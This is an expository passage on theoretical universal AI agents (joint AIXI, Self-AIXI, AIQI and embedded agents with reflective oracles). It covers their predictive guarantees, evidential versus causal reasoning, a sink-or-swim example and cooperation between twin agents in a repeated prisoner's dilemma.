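Wyeth and Hutter start from a universal mixture ρ of joint models λ, each of which assigns probabilities to whole histories, actions included. They keep the mixture's conditional probabilities for percepts and let the agent plan with them as AIXI plans with ξ:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big[\gamma_t r_t+\cdots+\gamma_m r_m\big]\prod_{k=t}^{m}\rho(e_k\mid h_k,a_k)$$

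They call this agent joint AIXI. Choosing an action raises the weight of the joint models that made that action probable, as it did for the two robots that ran the same software. The choice can therefore change the forecast of the next percept, so joint AIXI follows SAEDT, with a universal mixture in place of a given model.

The change weakens AIXI's main guarantee. If the true environment μ is in AIXI's class, the mixture ξ always assigns the percepts at least w(μ) times their true probability, whatever the agent does. The corresponding guarantee for joint AIXI requires the class to contain the source of the whole history, both actions and percepts. But joint AIXI chooses the actions, and no program in the class can compute its choices.

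The agent might still learn to predict percepts even if its actions follow no computable pattern, because percepts can depend on actions in a simple way. Wyeth and Hutter tested this possibility in the worst case, treating the actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

### When each percept copies the action

In the test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1, observes nothing and receives a reward equal to its choice.

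AIXI learns the copying rule quickly. If the shortest program for the rule has 20 bits, ξ always gives the true percepts a joint probability of at least 2^(−20). Each time AIXI gives the true percept a probability below one half, that joint probability more than halves, so this can happen at most 20 times.

For joint AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter proved that some sequence of actions has

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho(e_k=a_k\mid h_k,a_k)\;\to\;0$$

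as t grows. They rely on a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about binary sequences in which every second bit repeats the bit before it. For some of these sequences, the universal mixture's probability for the repeated bit falls below a fixed number less than one infinitely often. Multiplying infinitely many such factors gives zero. It follows that no constant factor links the two agents' predictions in the way that would let joint AIXI inherit AIXI's guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI cannot inherit joint AIXI's predictions either.

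Part of the trouble comes from programs that stall, which can leave the probabilities of the possible next percepts adding up to less than one. The usual repair, normalisation, divides each probability by their total:

$$\hat\rho(e\mid h,a)=\frac{\rho(e\mid h,a)}{\sum_{e'}\rho(e'\mid h,a)}$$

With this change, the probability of the true next percept tends to one in every deterministic environment of the class, for any infinite sequence of actions. The copying environment is deterministic, so the normalised mixture learns it. The probability of the wrong reward therefore becomes negligible relative to that of the right one, so the original error must have come from assigning probability to the history ending.

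The positive result gives no rate of convergence. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to stochastic environments, but they leave the question open.

Nobody has shown whether joint AIXI would produce a bad sequence of actions. Such a sequence must be uncomputable, but joint AIXI's policy is uncomputable too, so computability alone does not rule this out. If joint AIXI always chose 1 from some point on in the copying environment, the whole history would be computable and its predictions would converge. To fail there, it would have to keep switching between the two actions in a pattern that no program can generate.

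### A mixture with both kinds of prediction

The mixture that Wyeth and Hutter build by extracting an environment from each joint model avoids the failure. Its formula is

$$\sum_{\lambda}w(\lambda)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\lambda(e_k\mid h_k,a_k)$$

The universal joint mixture ρ is one of the joint models λ, so the sum includes joint AIXI's predictor. It also includes AIXI's predictor, because ξ combined with a coin-tossing policy is another joint model in the class. The new mixture therefore gives the percepts at least a constant times the probability that either predictor gives them, and it learns the copying environment as AIXI does.

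This is why Wyeth and Hutter describe it as giving some weight to both CDT and EDT. Suppose the first robot gives equal weight to the causal forecast, in which its way is blocked with probability 0.5, and the evidential forecast, in which that probability is 0.68. If the robot finds the way blocked, the weight of the evidential forecast rises to 0.68/1.18, or about 0.58. If it finds the way clear, that weight falls to 0.32/0.82, or about 0.39.

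In Newcomb's problem, the evidential hypothesis works like an action-following program, so an agent that divides its weight between the evidential and causal hypotheses would behave like an evidentialist unless it was almost certain of the causal one.

### Self-AIXI

An agent can predict its own actions without treating them as evidence about the world. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined an agent called Self-AIXI that keeps two separate mixtures. One is AIXI's mixture of environments ν, with weights w that change only with percepts. The other is a mixture of policies π that the agent might be following, with weights ω that change only with its actions. The agent picks

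$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

where Q is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in environment ν and following π afterwards. Self-AIXI optimises its present action and predicts the rest. As it gathers records of its own choices, it comes to predict that it will keep choosing the best-looking action, so its estimates improve without a search through future plans.

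Catt and colleagues wanted a theory of learning algorithms such as MuZero, which train a policy to imitate the results of their own planning. They tested computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in two.

In a single Newcomb problem, no later choice matters, so Self-AIXI's rule reduces to AIXI's. If both agents give environments the same weights, they take the same boxes.

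Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers. The second, which they call "sensible off-policy", limits how much worse the agent would do after actions it does not normally take than on its usual path. They conjectured that the second assumption holds except for some exotic classes of environments.

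Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture. For any fixed number of planned steps, they constructed a computable environment and a programming language for measuring complexity such that the agent never converges to the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even though its hypothesis class contains the truth. Self-AIXI is the case of one planned step. If the number of planned steps grows without limit, the agents approach the best response to their beliefs, and the assumption is no longer necessary.

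Kim and Lee report that Self-AIXI is nearly optimal in the long run without the special assumption. The agent in the counterexample never tries actions at random, so the two results conflict only if Kim and Lee's version never does either.

Their main subject is a different agent, AIQI, which has no environment model. It predicts the return z, the discounted sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps, that will follow each available action. Each hypothesis φ takes the history and the action as inputs, and its weight changes by the factor

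$$\frac{\phi(z\mid h,a)}{\psi(z\mid h,a)}$$

where ψ is the mixture of all the hypotheses. The probability of the action is missing here too, so an agent can omit it without modelling the environment at all.

AIQI also takes a random action at a small fixed rate. Like other learners that explore at random, it would therefore learn to take both boxes in a repeated Newcomb game if the predictor could not foresee the individual random draws.

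### A joint model that can contain the agent

In July 2025, Wyeth combined joint AIXI's beliefs with Self-AIXI's way of choosing. His agent has a single mixture ρ over whole histories and takes the action with the highest expected reward given that action:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h\,a\Big]$$

The expectation covers the agent's later actions as well as its percepts. The agent's past and present actions both count as evidence about the world.

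To include the agent in its own hypothesis class, Wyeth lets the programs query a reflective oracle about whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above some threshold. A program could contradict the oracle by querying it about itself and outputting the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold, so this program outputs 1 half the time. With this oracle, a program in the class can compute the agent's policy. If a program can also compute the environment, the class contains the true source of the history, and the agent's predictions converge along the path it actually follows.

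Predicting its own later actions helps an agent that may lose control of them. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its circuits and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms because each time it plans to behave properly inside. Wyeth's agent can learn from its past actions that it misbehaves there, and stay out.

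If a fault always swaps two actions, the newer agent does worse than Wyeth's earlier variant of AIXI, which reconstructs its intended actions. The earlier variant can learn about the swap and send the opposite command. The newer agent sends the action that would have the better result if carried out, and the fault replaces it with the other one. Wyeth finds this acceptable because he thinks a decision theory should identify the best action for an agent that is in control.

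He also asks what would happen if the agent read its own source code and became nearly certain of its choices. The calculation stays defined because the mixture never gives a finite history probability zero. How the agent would behave as some of its action probabilities approach zero is an open problem.

### Sink or swim

An agent that distrusts its own later choices can reject a good plan. In an example that Wyeth credits to a commenter called Diffractor, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

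Suppose reaching the other island is worth 10, staying put 0 and drowning −100. If the agent expects to swim with probability p after jumping, it jumps only when 10p − 100(1 − p) is positive, so p must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. An agent with a lower p stays put and never learns that it would have swum. AIXI and joint AIXI would jump because they choose the later action as part of the plan. But agents that plan this way also expect to behave well in the irradiated room.

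Looking further ahead helps only up to a point. An agent that plans two steps can choose to jump and then swim, but if the crossing takes ten strokes and the agent might sink at any of them, it needs to plan eleven steps.

Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust solves the problem. In his theorem, an agent in a deterministic environment assigns a probability of at least 1 − δ to the true environment combined with its own policy. For small enough δ, the agent was supposed to come within any chosen margin of the best possible reward. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, and he doubts that it is true as stated. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates for actions outside its policy are accurate, but they can be too low.

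An original calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose the agent knows the environment and is 99 per cent sure that it follows its own decision rule. It assigns the other 1 per cent to the hypothesis that it acts at random, which would make jumping worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. Once the agent was in the water, the rule would recommend swimming. The table shows what the agent believes when it considers jumping, depending on what the rule recommends on the shore.

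| | Rule recommends staying | Rule recommends jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of following the rule, given a jump | 0 | 0.995 |
| Expected value of jumping | −45 | 9.72 |
| Better action | Stay | Jump |

Both columns are self-consistent. In the first, jumping would prove that the agent was not following its rule, so its 99 per cent confidence in the rule disappears when it considers the jump. The remaining 1 per cent of doubt then determines the forecast, and would do so even if it were smaller. This agent therefore meets the theorem's condition for every δ and still misses the other island.

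Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might repair the theorem. That would fit this example, where the agent needs something to select the second column over the first.

The trap depends on treating the present action as evidence about oneself. In Self-AIXI's formula above, the policy weights ω depend only on past actions. An agent that used this formula with the same beliefs would value jumping at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 45 = 9.45, even if it supposed that its rule recommended staying. Only the second column would then be consistent. But Wyeth notes that Catt and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the weights should depend on the present action, and he thinks they meant them to.

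### Cooperating with a twin

Meulemans and colleagues (November 2025) apply joint AIXI's planning rule to classes of joint models that contain the agent. They use reflective oracles and a related device of their own. The table compares the agents.

| Agent | Do its actions change its beliefs about the world? | Later actions | Is the agent in its own class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | Planned | No |
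| Joint AIXI | Yes | Planned | No |
| Self-AIXI | No | Predicted | By assumption |
| Wyeth's agent | Yes | Predicted | Yes, with an oracle |
| Meulemans and colleagues' main agent | Yes | Planned | Yes, with an oracle |

An agent's beliefs are "coupled" if its policy carries information about its environment. With decoupled beliefs, an agent that predicts its own actions makes the same choices as an ordinary one. With coupled beliefs, it can reason that similar agents behave similarly, and this can change what it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

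In their main example, two identical agents play the game repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. The payoffs are the same as in Soares and Fallenstein's game between copies. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither agent knows that the other is a copy. Each initially assigns probability α to the other following the same policy as itself, and 1 − α to the other following a policy drawn independently from the same prior.

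Suppose that both have defected for k rounds, and let m_k be the prior probability that a policy does this against a defector. The probability that the other player is a twin is then

$$p=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

Cooperating yields 1 more than defecting if the other agent is a twin, and 1 less if it is not. If the agent assigns probability p to the other being a twin, the expected advantage of cooperating is p − (1 − p), so the agent cooperates when p exceeds one half.

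For example, suppose that α is 0.1, the policy "always defect" has 5 per cent of the prior over policies, and each further defection eliminates half of the remaining weight.

| Mutual defections so far | m_k | Probability of a twin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.17 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.28 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.504 | Cooperate |

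Independent players would rarely make the same choices for so long, so even a run of mutual defection is evidence of a twin. Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. But if "always defect" had 20 per cent of the prior, p would never rise above 0.36 and the agents would always defect. An agent that updated only on percepts would defect in every round under either prior, because its own choice would give it no evidence about the other player's.

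Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent inside the world it models should reason evidentially. In their view, an intervention correctly represents an action that comes from outside a system, but an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe it models. Intervening on the agent's choice therefore discards useful information by cutting the links between that choice and similar choices elsewhere. They also chose the evidential rule because current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions.

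They suggest that their agent achieves part of what functional decision theory is meant to achieve, without having to evaluate what would happen if a program had a different output. The agent cooperates with its twin in the example. But it conditions on everything it has seen, so it would take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, as other agents that follow SAEDT do.

### Why a simplicity prior favours similar agents

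The case for cooperation in the example depends heavily on the probability α, so α needs a justification. Meulemans and colleagues appeal to simplicity, arguing that a universe with two identical agents, like the robot and its copy, gets more weight because one description covers both agents.

They measure the effect by comparing the weight of a joint model λ with the product of the total weights of its policy π and its environment ν:

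$$S(\lambda)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

They call this the degree of functional similarity. In the example of the two robots running the same software, each of the two joint models has weight 0.5. Each policy and each environment also has weight 0.5 on its own, so the product of their weights is 0.25, and S is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. For a robot with a 1,000-bit program and an environment that contains a copy of it, S is roughly 1,000 bits.

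They prove that under a universal simplicity prior, S has no upper bound across policies and environments. The result holds for every choice of universal programming language, with or without an oracle. It assumes at least two actions and two percepts, and covers joint models that give every history a positive probability and whose policy and environment are each computable by a machine of the relevant kind. The proof uses a policy and an environment that are both complex but share most of their code.

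The theorem shows that the prior strongly links some policies to some environments. It does not give the probability that a particular opponent is a twin, or guarantee that this probability exceeds the one half required for cooperation in the repeated game. Two agents may also share code that has little to do with the choice they face.

Meulemans and colleagues' second argument concerns accuracy. If λ is the true joint model, a mixture's total expected prediction error is at most −log₂ w(λ) bits. For the robot and its copy, this limit is about 1,000 bits with coupled beliefs and 2,000 with separate ones. These are only upper limits, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that coupled and separate priors can produce exactly the same predictions even when S is large for some joint models. They also prove that coupled beliefs predict at least as well as separate ones on average, but this average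 is weighted by the coupled prior itself, so the result would not persuade someone who doubted that prior.

The long-run results assume that the agent's class contains the true universe, including the agent, and that its mixture gives every history a positive probability. The agent's predictions then converge to the truth along the path of play. In repeated games where the players see each other's actions, the agents approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally given its beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts them. To predict one another consistently, the agents must all use the same oracle, which Meulemans and colleagues regard as a limitation. The agents are also uncomputable, and any practical approximation would probably leave the true universe out of its class.

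An agent's beliefs about actions it never takes remain unconstrained. Suppose two agents have always cooperated, and each receives 2 for doing so. If one believes that the other would defect whenever it did, it expects defecting to pay 1 and has good reason to keep cooperating. If it instead believes that the other would cooperate regardless, it expects defecting to pay 3 and would defect at the first opportunity. A history of mutual cooperation fits both beliefs equally well. To evaluate untried actions objectively, Meulemans and colleagues need someone to supply a probability distribution over the ways the agents may depend on each other.

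Coupled beliefs can also make an agent's mistakes harder to correct. AIXI may avoid an action because it wrongly expects the action to cause a disaster, whereas an agent with coupled beliefs may avoid it because merely choosing it would be evidence of living in a bad world. Meulemans and colleagues proved that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are coupled beliefs under which following that policy forever is the agent's best response.
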